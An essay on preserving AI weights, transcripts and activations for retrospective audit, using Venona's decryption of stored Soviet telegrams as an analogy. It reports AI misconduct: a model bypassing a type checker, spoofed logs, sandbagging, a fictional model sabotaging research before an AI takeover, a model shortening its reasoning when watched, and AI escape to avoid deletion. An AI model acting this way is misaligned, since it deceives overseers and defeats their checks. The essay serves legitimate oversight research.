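# Preserving AI weights, transcripts and activations for audit with future tools

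## What it means to keep AI records for a later audit

A retrospective audit examines an old AI model, or something it did, with questions or tools that nobody used at the time. It is possible only if somebody kept the model itself, the text record of its work and, where practical, the numbers it computed along the way. The most important purpose for AI safety is to find misalignment, meaning aims or dispositions that the model's developers did not intend and would reject. Developers test for misalignment before release, but their tests can miss it, and if they have deleted the model they can't run better tests on it later.

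### Why hidden aims defeat trial and error

Engineers usually make a technology safe by trial and error. When something breaks, they find out why and change the design. This works only for errors they can see. When a model hides its aims from the people who test it, a failure looks like a pass. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, describes how a system becomes deceptively misaligned, evaluators miss the misalignment because the system deceives them, and the developer deploys it.

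Fixing the failures that developers detect may not help with the ones they miss. Developers modify their models repeatedly, and a post co-written by Westover and Khandelwal on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, compares the effect to training by reward, which tends to find whatever flaws the scoring has. If each round of changes pushes the model slightly towards misalignment, and developers keep checking with the same measure, the model may eventually become misaligned in a way that the measure doesn't detect. This is a conjecture, and the toy models behind it don't establish how strong the push is in real systems.

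*We need 3rd party training run assessments*, a post from the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, defines scheming as an AI covertly pursuing misaligned goals while deliberately concealing its intentions or capabilities. A scheming model can escape detection only if two conditions hold. It must choose when to misbehave well enough to do nothing egregious while its developers have effective oversight, and the developers must understand its reasoning too poorly to work out how it would have acted in other circumstances. The case for an archive rests on the second condition, because that one depends on the examiners' methods as well as on the model. If a copy still exists, somebody in 2030 may be able to understand a model that nobody could understand in 2026. Scheming of this kind is still hypothetical, since according to the post nobody has yet seen a schemer emerge in the wild.

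Some researchers expect to catch misalignment in time without keeping records for a later audit. Bumpers, a plan on the AI company Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, is based on the hypothesis that it is feasible to detect misalignment in early AGI systems (AIs with roughly human-level general ability). If that is right, testers would find most of what an archive could reveal before the systems were released. An archive is meant for the cases testers miss, and it would also let people check afterwards how often that happened.

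People tend to discover a hidden adversary late, when somebody defects, the damage grows too large to miss, or somebody finds evidence in old records. For AI, the nearest thing to a defector would be a misaligned model that admits it is misaligned. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* proposes paying models to do so, and begins with a story in which nobody makes such a deal. In March 2028, a fictional lab has a model, CoCo-Q, that can do all of the lab's software engineering. CoCo-Q is misaligned but too weak to seize control, so it behaves well nearly all the time, apart from quietly sabotaging some of the research that might expose it. The lab never finds out. In December 2028, it deploys a stronger misaligned model, CoCo-R, which eventually leads to an AI takeover.

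Visible damage may not show why an AI system caused it. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on investigating AI incidents, imagines a company that catches its model deleting the code that monitors it. The model could have been subverting oversight or trying to make the system faster. The post goes through ten alarming behaviours from the research literature for which investigators later found a benign explanation. It distinguishes misalignment, where the system knew it was violating the user's intent and went ahead, from a mistake, where the system did harm without realising it. Investigators need records of what happened to tell the two apart, so they need an archive even when the damage is visible. The historical precedent for relying on an archive is Venona, the American project that read wartime Soviet messages years after Soviet officials had sent them.

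### What there is to keep

The same post describes a small experiment that produces every kind of record an archive might hold. The researchers asked Moonshot AI's model Kimi K2 Thinking to make a software library run a type checker (a program that looks for certain mistakes in code) before accepting any change, and then to submit one small file. The library already had many type errors, so the new check blocked the submission. The model could either fix all the errors or violate its instructions by bypassing the check, which it did in 13% of runs.

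The weights existed before the run began. They are the numbers a model learns in training, and a large model has hundreds of billions of them or more. Together with the inference code (the software that does the computing), they make up the trained model and let people run it again. The weights do not change while the model works, and whatever disposes Kimi to dodge tedious work is somewhere in them. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one moment, during training or at its end. Apollo's post argues for examining the intermediate checkpoints, because a model that is only beginning to game its training will probably spell out some of the reasoning, and by the final checkpoint it may no longer need to. Its author sees a somewhat over 50% chance that scheming would be detectable at some point in training and much harder to detect at the end.

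Restoring a working model takes more than its weights. The speech recognition project described in *From a Multilingual Streaming ASR Backbone to Kenyan-Language Systems* (2026) saves each finished model as one file containing the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer, which splits text into the short pieces a model processes. That file is enough to restore the model in a compatible software environment, but resuming training requires separate training checkpoints with additional state.

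The transcript is the full text record of the run: the instructions, the inputs, the model's reasoning text, its tool calls and their results, and its outputs. For Kimi, it would include the job description, each command, the long list of type errors, the blocked submission, the workaround and the closing message to the user. It would not include the library itself, so the post on warning shots also recommends snapshots of the file system, as a minimum for reproducing an incident. A transcript can also contain spoofed records, which are log entries that show an action or result other than the one that occurred. For example, a line might show that the type checker ran and found no errors when the model had switched it off.

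The chain of thought is the part of a transcript where the model writes out its reasoning before or between its answers and actions. Kimi's contained remarks like "Fixing the errors would be a lot of work", which the commands alone would not have shown. The *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025) from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI agents, contains 10,919 agent transcripts from 21 models on 403 tasks. METR used other language models to check transcripts for cheating and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). The best of these monitors, given the chain of thought where it was available, caught 80% to 90% of the bad runs while wrongly flagging 5% of the good ones. METR found that access to the chain of thought was key to detecting sandbagging. A monitor that catches known kinds of bad behaviour might still miss a model that keeps its real reasons out of the text.

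Activations are the temporary numbers a model computes as it processes each token. When the message about the blocked submission enters Kimi, each layer of the network turns it into a new set of numbers, which depend on the weights and on everything earlier in the run, and the last layer produces the model's next token. The machine normally discards these numbers afterwards. *Model weight preservation*, an essay from a blog on digital minds, distinguishes what a model learned in training, which is in its weights, from anything it picks up during a conversation, which is in temporary activations or in memory outside the weights. Someone with only Kimi's weights can study what it tends to do, but cannot recover what it did in a particular run.

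Auditors may be able to recompute the activations by feeding a stored transcript through the stored weights, but this process, called replay, requires more than those two files. *ReplayAudit* (2026) concerns a related problem, checking whether a contractor carried out the training that a client paid for. Re-running its audits requires the saved arrays of numbers, the matching versions of the model and data, and compatible processors and software. Its public archive lists the locations and digital fingerprints of 172 of the large files but does not include the files themselves.

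### Asking a new question, using a new tool

*Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes safety testers, who look at what a system might do, from auditors and forensic investigators, who look at what it did. Investigators need a system that stores its past decisions with explanations, or that can produce the explanations later. To test variations, such as a higher income for an applicant, they also need the system to respond as it would have at the time. The paper warns that this could take a lot of resources for models that keep learning in use.

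Keeping AI records lets auditors investigate questions that nobody had thought of when the records were made. Suppose nobody wonders whether Kimi avoids tedious work until its third year of use. Auditors could start with the transcripts saved from its first year. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) recommends turning the research question into concrete signals that a transcript could contain, building a scanner to look for them in places such as the tool calls or the chain of thought, and checking a sample of the results. *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), follows up work in which the center used AI tools of this kind to find cheating in its own evaluations. Transcript audits can begin as soon as someone thinks of a question, but they can examine only what the model wrote or did through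 its tools.

In the other form of audit, auditors apply a new tool to the old record. An interpretability tool extracts meaning from a model's weights or activations rather than from its outputs. If auditors replayed the Kimi run with a future tool, they might learn whether the model, when it bypassed the check, represented the user as likely to object. Nobody can say when such a tool will exist or how reliable it would be.

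A stored model can't be read like a document. *Computation, not weight access* (2026) found that a language model without tools could work out what small clinical prediction networks do from their raw weights only for networks of up to about a thousand weights. With a calculation tool, it managed networks of up to 38,401 weights, but it did just as well when given only the networks' predictions instead of their weights. These networks are tiny next to Kimi and contain nothing hidden, so the result may not carry over. If it does, much of an old model's value would lie in being able to run it and experiment on it.

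### Other reasons to keep old models

AI companies and researchers already have reasons for keeping models, most of them unrelated to audit. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) promises to keep the weights of the company's released models and gives four reasons: models may misbehave to avoid being replaced, users grow attached to them, researchers want to study past models, and the models might have welfare. It does not mention a later search for hidden misalignment. The reason for keeping a model matters because each one calls for different material, held in a different way.

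Users want a model to stay available. Häggström's *On model weight preservation* recalls that a public outcry made OpenAI bring back GPT-4o after retiring it in August 2025. Keeping a model available for users doesn't require keeping any transcripts or intermediate checkpoints. Researchers who compare model generations need old weights that still run, as auditors do, but these researchers don't need the records of ordinary use. Developers have another reason to keep checkpoints. *V and V takes on pacing the frontier*, a proposal from a specialist in testing chips and autonomous vehicles, recommends rewinding a model's training to the point where it went wrong, trying a fix and checking the result. A developer who kept checkpoints only for this purpose could delete them once the model works.

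An archive kept for the sake of model welfare would look much like one kept for audit. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) want developers to store enough to reconstruct the most advanced AIs, so that people could later revive them and improve their existence. Ideally, developers would store the full state of every running copy at every step, but Bostrom and Shulman think this is probably too expensive. They would settle for the state at the end of each run, or for the model, random seeds and user inputs needed to derive that state exactly. They suggest spending around 0.1% of the cost of running the AI, and mention AI safety as a side benefit. The essay on digital minds is more doubtful that saving weights would do a model any good. It compares weights to DNA, because preserving a person's DNA does not keep the person alive. One intact file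 is enough for an auditor, but it does not save the being that matters if that being is a particular running copy or conversation.

Proposals to bargain with AIs come closest to audit. *Do not delete your misaligned AGI* argues that a misaligned AI has every reason to try to escape if it expects to be deleted, but if it expects to be stored, it could cooperate and be rewarded once people can judge what its cooperation was worth. Its author thinks it fairly unlikely that all the necessary assumptions hold, but supports the policy because it costs almost nothing. Redwood Research also proposes storing an AI's weights, important conversations and records of its actions, so that people can judge whether it kept its side of a deal when better interpretability tools exist. These proposals don't require AIs to have feelings. Alexa Pan, who studies such deals at Redwood, says in Transformer's *Making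 deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* that AIs need only respond to the incentives.

A deal with an AI requires the AI to believe that the archive will be kept. *Proof of retention* points out that a company could secretly delete an old model, and suggests regular cryptographic proofs that the company still has the file. An auditor doesn't need to convince the model of anything, and might prefer that it knew less about which records people keep, since a model that expects its writing to be read can be more careful about what it writes.

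Storing a model can also create safety risks. A commenter on *Do not delete your misaligned AGI* objects that a stored copy makes escape easier, because another AI could let it out. Häggström considers a model found after release to have extremely dangerous capabilities. He thinks keeping its weights could be unacceptably reckless, since a thief or another AI might get them out. Auditors would also most want to examine this kind of model.

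### The work involved

An archive built for audit takes several kinds of work, roughly in this order:

1. Store the right things. Nobody can keep every checkpoint, transcript and activation, so somebody has to choose before knowing what will matter.
2. Protect the records from gaps and tampering, including tampering by the model, if it can reach the logging software.
3. Hold the archive for years, and settle who may open it and when to delete a model.
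4. Search the transcripts for runs that deserve attention, and work out whether a suspicious one shows misalignment or a mistake.
5. Examine the old weights and activations with whatever tools exist by then.
6. Act in time. The detection lag, which is the time between a harmful act and its discovery, has to end before irreversible harm, meaning harm after which people can no longer restore the earlier state or correct the system that caused it. In Redwood's story, the lab had about nine months between CoCo-Q's quiet sabotage and the deployment of CoCo-R.

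## How Venona turned stored messages into identified spies

Venona ran from 1 February 1943 to 1 October 1980. American codebreakers, later joined by British ones, produced about 3,000 translations of secret Soviet telegrams from the 1940s, and the translations led investigators to spies in the US government, the British diplomatic service and the wartime atomic bomb project. Two histories from the National Security Agency (NSA), the successor to the Army unit that began the work, are the best guide to the dates. One is *Venona Story* (2019), a short public account by Robert Louis Benson. The other is a long study by Benson and the codebreaker Cecil Phillips, which NSA (1995) first issued as a top-secret document.

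### Collecting messages nobody could read

The US Army began regularly intercepting Soviet diplomatic telegrams in 1939, as part of a general effort to monitor foreign governments' communications. In the early 1930s, both the Navy and the Army had tried and failed to break the messages of Amtorg, a Soviet trading company. The Army therefore set the new telegrams aside for future study and put its codebreakers to work on Japanese, German and Italian messages.

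The copies came from Army radio operators, who took down transmissions chiefly at Fort Sam Houston in Texas, and from officers who photographed telegrams at the cable companies. In January 1940, the head of RCA agreed to let an Army officer spend six months at the company "to pursue a course of study", a cover story for looking through the traffic. After the attack on Pearl Harbor, wartime censorship required the companies to give the government a copy of every international message. The Army seems to have relied on these copies and cut back its own collecting. Then the censors' copies dropped off for several months in 1942, for reasons that NSA's internal history could not establish, and hundreds of Soviet intelligence messages from that year are missing.

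Britain kept even less. Its codebreakers stopped most of their work on Soviet ciphers after Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941. John Tiltman, one of the most senior, recalled in 1979 that they had a room full of unsorted Russian traffic and "just threw the lot away". It isn't clear whether this happened in 1941 or later in the war. When analysts eventually turned to the messages between Moscow and the KGB's London office, they had only a small set, mostly from September 1945.

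The reason the Americans began reading their stored telegrams in 1943 is uncertain. Haynes and Klehr (2017) write in *Venona* that Colonel Carter Clarke of Army intelligence wanted to know whether Stalin was seeking a separate peace with Germany. NSA's internal history reports finding no policy papers on the decision and cites a senior codebreaker who called it more or less inevitable, since Clarke wanted the Army to keep working on every important country. On either account, catching spies was not the reason for starting the project. The Army had been collecting the KGB's telegrams since 1939, but its codebreakers did not recognise them as the KGB's until 1946.

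The first staff were Gene Grabeel, who had been a schoolteacher weeks earlier, and Lieutenant Leonard Zubko, a young engineer who knew Russian. They worked in whispers at Arlington Hall, a former girls' school in Virginia, and began by sorting several filing cabinets of telegrams by date and route. Analysts eventually found that five Soviet organisations shared the diplomatic channels, each with its own codebook. These were the trade officials, the diplomats, the KGB, military intelligence (GRU) and naval intelligence. The KGB did not take that name until 1954 and was the NKVD for part of this period, but *Venona* (Hatch, 2022) uses the later name throughout, as most histories do. The trade officials, who were mostly arranging wartime supplies from the United States, sent about three quarters of the traffic.

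### A codebook under a one-time pad

A Soviet clerk encrypted a telegram in two stages. First, the clerk replaced each word or phrase with a number, called a code group, from a codebook. The KGB's codebook had 9,999 code groups and a table for spelling out words it didn't contain. Then the clerk disguised each code group by adding a number from a one-time pad, a booklet of random numbers that only the sender and receiver were supposed to have. These random numbers are called the key.

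In a simplified example, the codebook gives 3412 for a word and the next number on the pad is 5926. The clerk adds them one digit at a time and never carries a ten to the next column:

- 3 + 5 = 8
- 4 + 9 = 13, written as 3
- 1 + 2 = 3
- 2 + 6 = 8

The clerk sends 8338. In Moscow, another clerk turns to the same page, subtracts 5926 in the same way, gets 3412 and looks it up.

Someone who intercepts 8338 without a copy of the pad learns nothing about the word. The code group might have been 3412 with the key 5926, or 7085 with the key 1353, since both give 8338. Every possible code group has exactly one key that fits, and if the pad is random, those keys are all equally likely. Even a stolen codebook would not help. This security depends on using each page for only one message.

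Suppose another clerk uses the same page for a second message, and at the same place on the page encrypts the code group 7085:

| | First message | Second message |
|---|---|---|
| Code group | 3412 | 7085 |
| Key | 5926 | 5926 |
| Number sent | 8338 | 2901 |

The eavesdropper now subtracts one intercepted number from the other, again digit by digit and without borrowing. Here, 8338 − 2901 = 6437, which is also the result of subtracting the original code groups, 3412 − 7085. In general, if A and B are the code groups and K is the key, then (A + K) − (B + K) = A − B. The key cancels out, so the result depends only on the two messages.

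The codebreaker can use the difference to test a guess about one message on the other, although the difference alone reveals neither. If the codebreaker guesses that the second message has 7085 in this position, adding 7085 to 6437 gives 3412 for the first message. Any guess would produce some number, so a single result proves little. Over a long stretch, though, correct guesses keep producing code groups that make sense together and turn up in other messages, while wrong guesses produce a jumble.

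### Finding the reused pages

The Soviet clerks reused pages unknowingly. Some time after the German invasion, the KGB centre that made the pads produced an extra set of some of them, probably under the pressure of the German advance. The KGB's New York office might get one set and the Soviet purchasing commission in Washington the other. Each clerk used every page once, as the rules required, but a clerk in another office had the same page.

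Lieutenant Richard Hallock, an archaeologist in peacetime, discovered the weakness in October 1943. He used IBM punched-card machines to compare the first and last five groups of 10,000 trade messages. Messages that open with the same standard phrase and use the same key begin with similar ciphertext, and several pairs were too similar to be chance. Further work turned up thousands of key pages that had been used twice, but none used three times. This discouraged the codebreakers, because most experts believed that solving either of two messages on the same page would require at least one more.

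The codebreakers got past this obstacle by using trade messages. Intelligence officers had almost no interest in their contents, but the messages were repetitive and therefore easy to guess. In 1945 Samuel Chew, a former English professor, worked out that the clerks listed goods and quantities in a regular order and included totals as a check. If a cargo list and a KGB telegram were enciphered with the same key page, a codebreaker could predict parts of the list and use them to uncover parts of the telegram.

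On 1 May 1944 the KGB made such pairs easier to find by changing how clerks told the receiver which page to use. Clerks had been sending a lightly disguised page number, but now they sent the first number on the page itself, unencrypted. The codebreakers had an index of probable keys, which they had built by predicting the opening code groups of trade messages and subtracting them from what the clerks had sent. In November 1944 Genevieve Feinstein suspected that the opening numbers of messages in one unidentified system were raw key and suggested looking them up in this index. Within days her colleagues found several hundred reused pages, though they still didn't know that the messages belonged to the KGB.

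### From numbers to Russian

Once the analysts removed the key, they had strings of code groups from a KGB codebook that no American had seen. Meredith Gardner, a language teacher who joined the project as the war ended, worked out what the groups meant from how the KGB used them. The work was slow, and by early 1947 the analysts had identified 2,600 of the codebook's groups but had found Russian meanings for only 320.

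Even so, Gardner could read parts of some messages. On 31 July 1946 he extracted a phrase from a telegram sent from New York nearly two years earlier. On 13 December he read one about the 1944 presidential election. On 20 December he broke into another telegram from 1944 and found a list of the leading scientists on the Manhattan Project, the American atomic bomb programme. By the spring of 1947 he had messages showing that somebody in the War Department was giving the Soviets highly classified information.

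In 1945 an American team found a photocopy of a partly burned KGB codebook in a German castle. Many people believe this codebook made the Venona decryptions possible, but it belonged to an older system and sat unrecognised until 1953, when another breakthrough by Chew allowed analysts to see which messages it fitted. It then helped them with messages from 1942 and 1943. Analysts kept making progress on old messages with new methods. During the 1950s an early computer program found reused key in GRU messages, and British analysts broke into the naval intelligence system, fourteen years after its most readable messages were sent.

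### How much the codebreakers read

By the end of 1944, Arlington Hall had about 150,000 Soviet messages of all kinds and had read none. It collected some 700,000 more over the next five years. Only about 30,000 of the total involved a reused page, which made them potentially solvable, and most of those concerned trade. The 3,000 or so translations amount to about one for every 280 messages collected.

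The success rate varied greatly with the office and the year, as these figures from NSA's public history show:

| Messages | Share the codebreakers could read |
|---|---|
| KGB, New York to Moscow, 1942 | 1.8% (23 of nearly 1,300) |
| KGB, New York to Moscow, 1943 | 15% (just over 200 of some 1,300) |
| KGB, New York to Moscow, 1944 | 49% |
| KGB, Washington to Moscow, 1945 | 1.5% (36 messages) |
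| Naval intelligence, Washington and Moscow, 1943 | about 50% |

New York's figures rose because more of its messages used duplicated pages each year, and the KGB's move to a new codebook also helped. The 1945 figure comes from a different office, so it doesn't mean the codebreakers' success in New York collapsed. Which messages they could read depended on which pads a Soviet factory had happened to copy, not on how important the messages were. Many translations also have gaps, some permanent.

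### From cover names to people

The telegrams seldom gave a spy's real name. President Roosevelt was KAPITAN, the Manhattan Project was ENORMOZ, and hundreds of agents and contacts had cover names that the KGB sometimes changed or gave to somebody else. Gardner noticed that ANTENNA and LIBERAL were the same man, whom the KGB had renamed in September 1944. One message mentioned that LIBERAL's wife was called Ethel. Gardner had found both cover names by 1947, but the FBI did not establish until 1950 that the man was Julius Rosenberg, an engineer who ran a group of spies.

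Gardner could not have got much further alone. The Army told the FBI about the telegrams in September 1947, and from October 1948 an FBI agent, Robert Lamphere, worked with Gardner constantly. Lamphere later wrote, in a passage quoted by Hatch, that he had no idea where the work would lead. He took details about a person from the telegrams, such as their job, travels or family, and the FBI looked for someone who matched.

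Defectors also supplied evidence. In 1945 Elizabeth Bentley, a KGB courier, gave the FBI a statement of about a hundred pages naming government employees who had passed her secrets. She had no documents, many people doubted her, and nobody was prosecuted for espionage directly on her word. The telegrams confirmed most of what she said, and her statement gave investigators a list of suspects to compare with the cover names. In November 1948 the FBI told Arlington Hall that ROBERT, DORA and PILOT were Greg Silvermaster, his wife Helen and their lodger, the core of a network that Bentley had worked with.

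A gap in a message could lead to a serious mistake. Gardner at first read a telegram of May 1944 as a description of ANTENNA. When the codebreakers recovered its first 24 code groups two years later, they realised it was Rosenberg's description of a friend he wanted to recruit. A note in another translation identified the cover name BUMBLE-BEE as David Greenglass, Rosenberg's brother-in-law, and somebody later corrected it by hand to the journalist Walter Lippmann. Cover names posed a further difficulty because the KGB also gave them to public figures, such as Lippmann, who had nothing to do with spying.

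Haynes and Klehr count 349 Americans with covert ties to Soviet intelligence and name fewer than half of them. Historians dispute both the identifications and what "covert ties" amounted to. The best-known dispute is about Alger Hiss, a State Department official whom a jury convicted of perjury in January 1950 after he denied being a spy. A single telegram from March 1945 describes an agent called ALES who had worked for the GRU since 1935. American analysts concluded that ALES was "probably Hiss", but his defenders reject this and have proposed another official. Other identifications are much harder to doubt because they rest on many telegrams and on confessions.

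Even a correct identification doesn't establish what the person did. A telegram records what a KGB officer told his superiors, and an officer might exaggerate his successes or count a talkative acquaintance as a source. NSA's internal history opens with a warning that a name in the telegrams is not certain proof of clandestine or illegal dealings with the Soviet services.

### The case of Klaus Fuchs

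Klaus Fuchs was a German-born British physicist who worked on the Manhattan Project. The dates of his case show how long each stage took.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 August 1941 | The GRU's London office reports renewed contact with Fuchs and passes on news of early work on an atomic bomb |
| 16 November 1944 | KGB New York mentions him in a telegram to Moscow |
| 10 April 1945 | Moscow tells New York that his information is of great value and includes its first details of electromagnetic separation, a way of enriching uranium |
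| June 1945 | Fuchs gives his courier, Harry Gold, a description of the plutonium bomb |
| 20 December 1946 | Gardner reads the first message about the Manhattan Project |
| 1947 to 1949 | Codebreakers decrypt messages about a source called REST and later CHARLES |
| Summer 1949 | Investigators identify REST and CHARLES as Fuchs |
| 29 August 1949 | The Soviet Union tests its first atomic bomb |
| January 1950 | Fuchs confesses to a British interrogator |

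The Army learned from Gardner's first atomic message that the KGB had information about the project, but identifying Fuchs took about two and a half more years. The crucial clues included a telegram about a technical report that REST had handed over, because investigators could find out who had written the report. Investigators could not show the telegram to a court, or even admit that it existed, so the British needed Fuchs to confess.

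Fuchs was identified within weeks of the Soviet test, four years after he had given away the bomb design and too late to take the information back. But his arrest ended his access to secrets at Britain's atomic research centre, where he was a senior scientist. His confession led the FBI to Gold, Gold led them to Greenglass, and Greenglass led them to Julius and Ethel Rosenberg, all in 1950.

### The spies who told Moscow

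Moscow heard early that the Americans were working on its telegrams. Bentley told the FBI that in the spring of 1944 her network had passed on a warning from Lauchlin Currie, an aide to President Roosevelt, that the United States was about to break the Soviet code. Currie denied it, but another official remembered him boasting that he had tipped off the Russians. The warning was exaggerated, since Arlington Hall couldn't then read any of the diplomatic systems. The KGB may have made its hurried change of 1 May 1944 in response. If so, the warning ended up helping the Americans, because the change gave Feinstein her opening.

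William Weisband was better placed to report on the work. He was a native Russian speaker who had reportedly been a KGB agent since 1934. He returned to Arlington Hall from an overseas post in the summer of 1944, the KGB reactivated him early in 1945, and he worked in the Russian section from that year until his arrest in 1950. The KGB therefore had an agent in the building before Gardner had read any of its messages, although the date on which Weisband first reported on Venona is uncertain. Popular accounts often mention a "Black Friday" on which the Soviets suddenly changed their ciphers. NSA's internal history dates it to 20 December 1949, which wasn't a Friday, and concludes that it made no real difference to Venona. The damage was to current intelligence, because American codebreakers soon lost access to many high-level Soviet military systems they had broken after the war, probably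 because of a spy.

Kim Philby, a British intelligence officer and Soviet agent, was posted to Washington from 1949 to 1951, where he occasionally visited Arlington Hall and regularly received summaries of the translations. He could therefore follow the search for HOMER, a source in the British embassy. The search had been slow, partly because the KGB spelled the name in several ways and sometimes wrote only "G." By 1951 investigators had settled on the diplomat Donald Maclean, but before anyone could question him, he fled to the Soviet Union that May with Guy Burgess, another British official who spied for Moscow.

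Weisband and Philby could warn Moscow about the investigations, and Moscow could change its ciphers and rescue some of its agents. But it could do nothing about the telegrams it had already sent, because the Americans had copies, which they went on reading for thirty years after Weisband's arrest.

### Evidence that stayed secret

Theodore Hall, a young American physicist at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, gave the Soviets information about the bomb independently of Fuchs. He was easier to identify than most because one telegram gave his real name, which let analysts connect him with the cover name MLAD. The FBI questioned him in 1951, but he admitted nothing and was never charged.

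The usual explanation for why Hall was never charged with espionage is that the telegrams were the only good evidence against him. Using them in court would have meant revealing Venona, and unlike Fuchs, Hall did not confess. Weisband also avoided an espionage charge, but he went to prison for a year for contempt of court after failing to appear before a grand jury.

Moscow had known about Venona since the 1940s, but the project stayed secret from the American public until July 1995, when the Director of Central Intelligence released the first translations (Benson and Warner, 1996, foreword to *Venona*). Until then, historians had to argue about Bentley's truthfulness and the Rosenbergs' guilt without evidence that the government had held for more than forty years.

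### The conditions for success

Venona depended on five conditions, and an archive of AI records would need some counterpart to each of them.

1. **People kept the records before anyone could read them.** Hallock's comparison worked because he had trade messages from 1942 and early 1943. Phillips thought that the same test on messages from the following year would have found nothing.
2. **The adversary made an error.** Skill was no substitute for it. The GRU's Washington office had a separate cipher, which presumably carried its espionage reports, and no one ever read a word of it. Nor could anyone read what the KGB and GRU sent from New York between 1939 and 1941.
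3. **Investigators had outside corroboration.** They needed personnel files, defectors and confessions to connect a cover name to a person, and these became harder to find as the years passed. When NSA reviewed the project in January 1980, its reasons for closing it included the age of the messages and the difficulty of locating other evidence to go with them.
4. **The adversary had not fully compromised the readers.** Weisband and Philby knew a great deal about the work, but neither of them controlled it. They could not destroy the messages or decide which ones the analysts would study.
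5. **An institution was able to act.** The Army's own counterintelligence staff studied Gardner's early translations and then dropped out, and the cases moved quickly only after the FBI assigned Lamphere. The project also needed protection from its own government. Frank Rowlett, a senior codebreaker, recalled decades later that Clarke had come to Arlington Hall, probably in 1944, with an order from the White House to stop work on Soviet diplomatic messages. Clarke delivered the order and told them to ignore it.

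## Choosing what to store: weights, transcripts or activations

An AI developer can keep all its weights and transcripts and find out later which ones matter, much as the Army did with the first Soviet telegrams at Arlington Hall, which fit in several filing cabinets. Activations are too bulky for this, so developers usually discard them and recompute them if an audit needs them. Recomputing works only if the developer has saved several small things that are easy to overlook, and it doesn't work at all for some kinds of model.

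### How much room each record takes

Consider an illustrative model with a trillion weights, 100 layers and a width of 16,384, which means that each layer passes 16,384 numbers to the next for every token. It isn't any particular company's model, though Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese*, an essay on how AI models reason, also puts modern frontier models at around 100 layers. If every number takes 2 bytes, the sizes are:

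- Weights: 1 trillion × 2 bytes = 2 TB
- Activations for one token: 100 × 16,384 × 2 bytes = about 3.3 MB
- Activations for a transcript of a million tokens: about 3.3 TB
- Text of the same transcript, at about 4 bytes a token: 4 MB

The activations from one long run take up more storage than the whole model, and about 800,000 times as much as the text. These figures are underestimates because they leave out the numbers each layer computes internally.

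Ordinary cloud storage for several terabytes costs a few hundred dollars a year. The table uses a rounded price of $100 per terabyte per year for a single copy. Archive services that take hours to return a file are cheaper.

| Record | Size | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Final weights | 2 TB | $200 |
| 100 intermediate checkpoints | 200 TB | $20,000 |
| Training text of 30 trillion tokens | 120 TB | $12,000 |
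| Text of a million transcripts, each a million tokens long | 4 TB | $400 |
| Activations for those transcripts | 3.3 million TB | $330 million |

The largest AI companies process more than a trillion tokens a day, so a year of their transcripts would take up well over 1,000 TB, which they can still afford to store. Images add to this total. If a computer-use agent takes a thousand 1 MB screenshots in a run, they take up 250 times as much space as a million tokens of text.

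### What each record can show an auditor

Auditors need the weights to test the old model in situations that nobody tried while it was in use, and to recompute the activations from past runs. If intermediate checkpoints were also stored, auditors who find a bad disposition in the final model can test earlier copies to see when it appeared, then look up what the developer was training the model on at the time.

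Transcripts show what a model did and often part of the reason. In July 2026, several OpenAI models autonomously attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A policy expert interviewed in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model* (Kahn, 2026) said that reading the models' chains of thought was one of the only ways to piece together what had happened. Ryan Greenblatt, who led Redwood Research's inquiry into the attack, wrote that the inquiry would have been greatly hindered without these records, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana para vigilar cómo “piensa” la IA* (2026). Only the developer can keep complete transcripts. Raschka, who writes about how language models work, points out that OpenAI has hidden most of the reasoning text from users since its first reasoning model, o1, so a customer's copy of a conversation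 lacks most of the reasoning.

The chain of thought may be less useful in future archives. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), writes that the company's ability to rely on monitoring it is "progressively diminishing", partly because models now do much more without writing any reasoning down and are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning. In tests, OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, substantially harder to monitor than earlier models. In one test, according to Infobae, Astra wrote a shorter chain of thought when testers merely told it that someone was monitoring. However, OpenAI reports no evidence that Astra conceals reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, and its findings that the model could evade monitors come largely from tests in which the model was instructed to try.

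Activations contain what the model computed, whether or not it appears in the transcript. They therefore offer the best chance of detecting misbehavior in a run whose transcript looks innocent, if someone develops tools good enough to read them. Auditors who can neither find nor recompute the activations can't investigate what the model was representing when it acted.

### Why recomputing usually beats storing

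In an ordinary language model, the weights and the tokens determine the activations, apart from small numerical differences, so replay can recover them.

Replay also costs less than the original run. A model has to write its tokens one at a time, because each depends on those before it, but an auditor already has them all and can process many at once. This is often three to five times faster, according to *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), a study of how to check an AI provider's work. For the illustrative model, replaying a million-token transcript would take about 5 × 10^18 arithmetic operations, or a few hours on one current AI chip, although the model would have to be spread across many chips. At a few dollars per chip-hour, a replay would cost perhaps $10 to $20. Storing the same activations would cost $330 a year, which would save money only if auditors returned to the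 same run more than about twenty times a year, and they will probably never open most transcripts.

Replaying a recorded transcript through the model is easier than getting the model to generate the same transcript again. During regeneration, one different word early on can change everything after it. A replay feeds the model the recorded words, so a small numerical error can't change the text that follows.

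### What replay needs

For an exact replay, the developer needs to save, besides the weights, everything that affected the model's input or the way the computer processed it:

| Save | Because |
|---|---|
| The tokenizer and the token numbers themselves | The same text can often split into tokens in several ways |
| The inference code and its settings | Another version may handle long inputs or token positions differently |
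| The numerical precision | A model that runs on 4-bit weights differs slightly from the 16-bit original |
| The system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions | It comes first, and all later activations depend on it |
| Tool results and images, exactly as the model received them | Web pages change, and software often resizes images before the model sees them |
| Adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that customise a model | Without them the auditor is replaying a different model |
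| Any memory carried over from earlier runs | It was part of the input even if the user never saw it |

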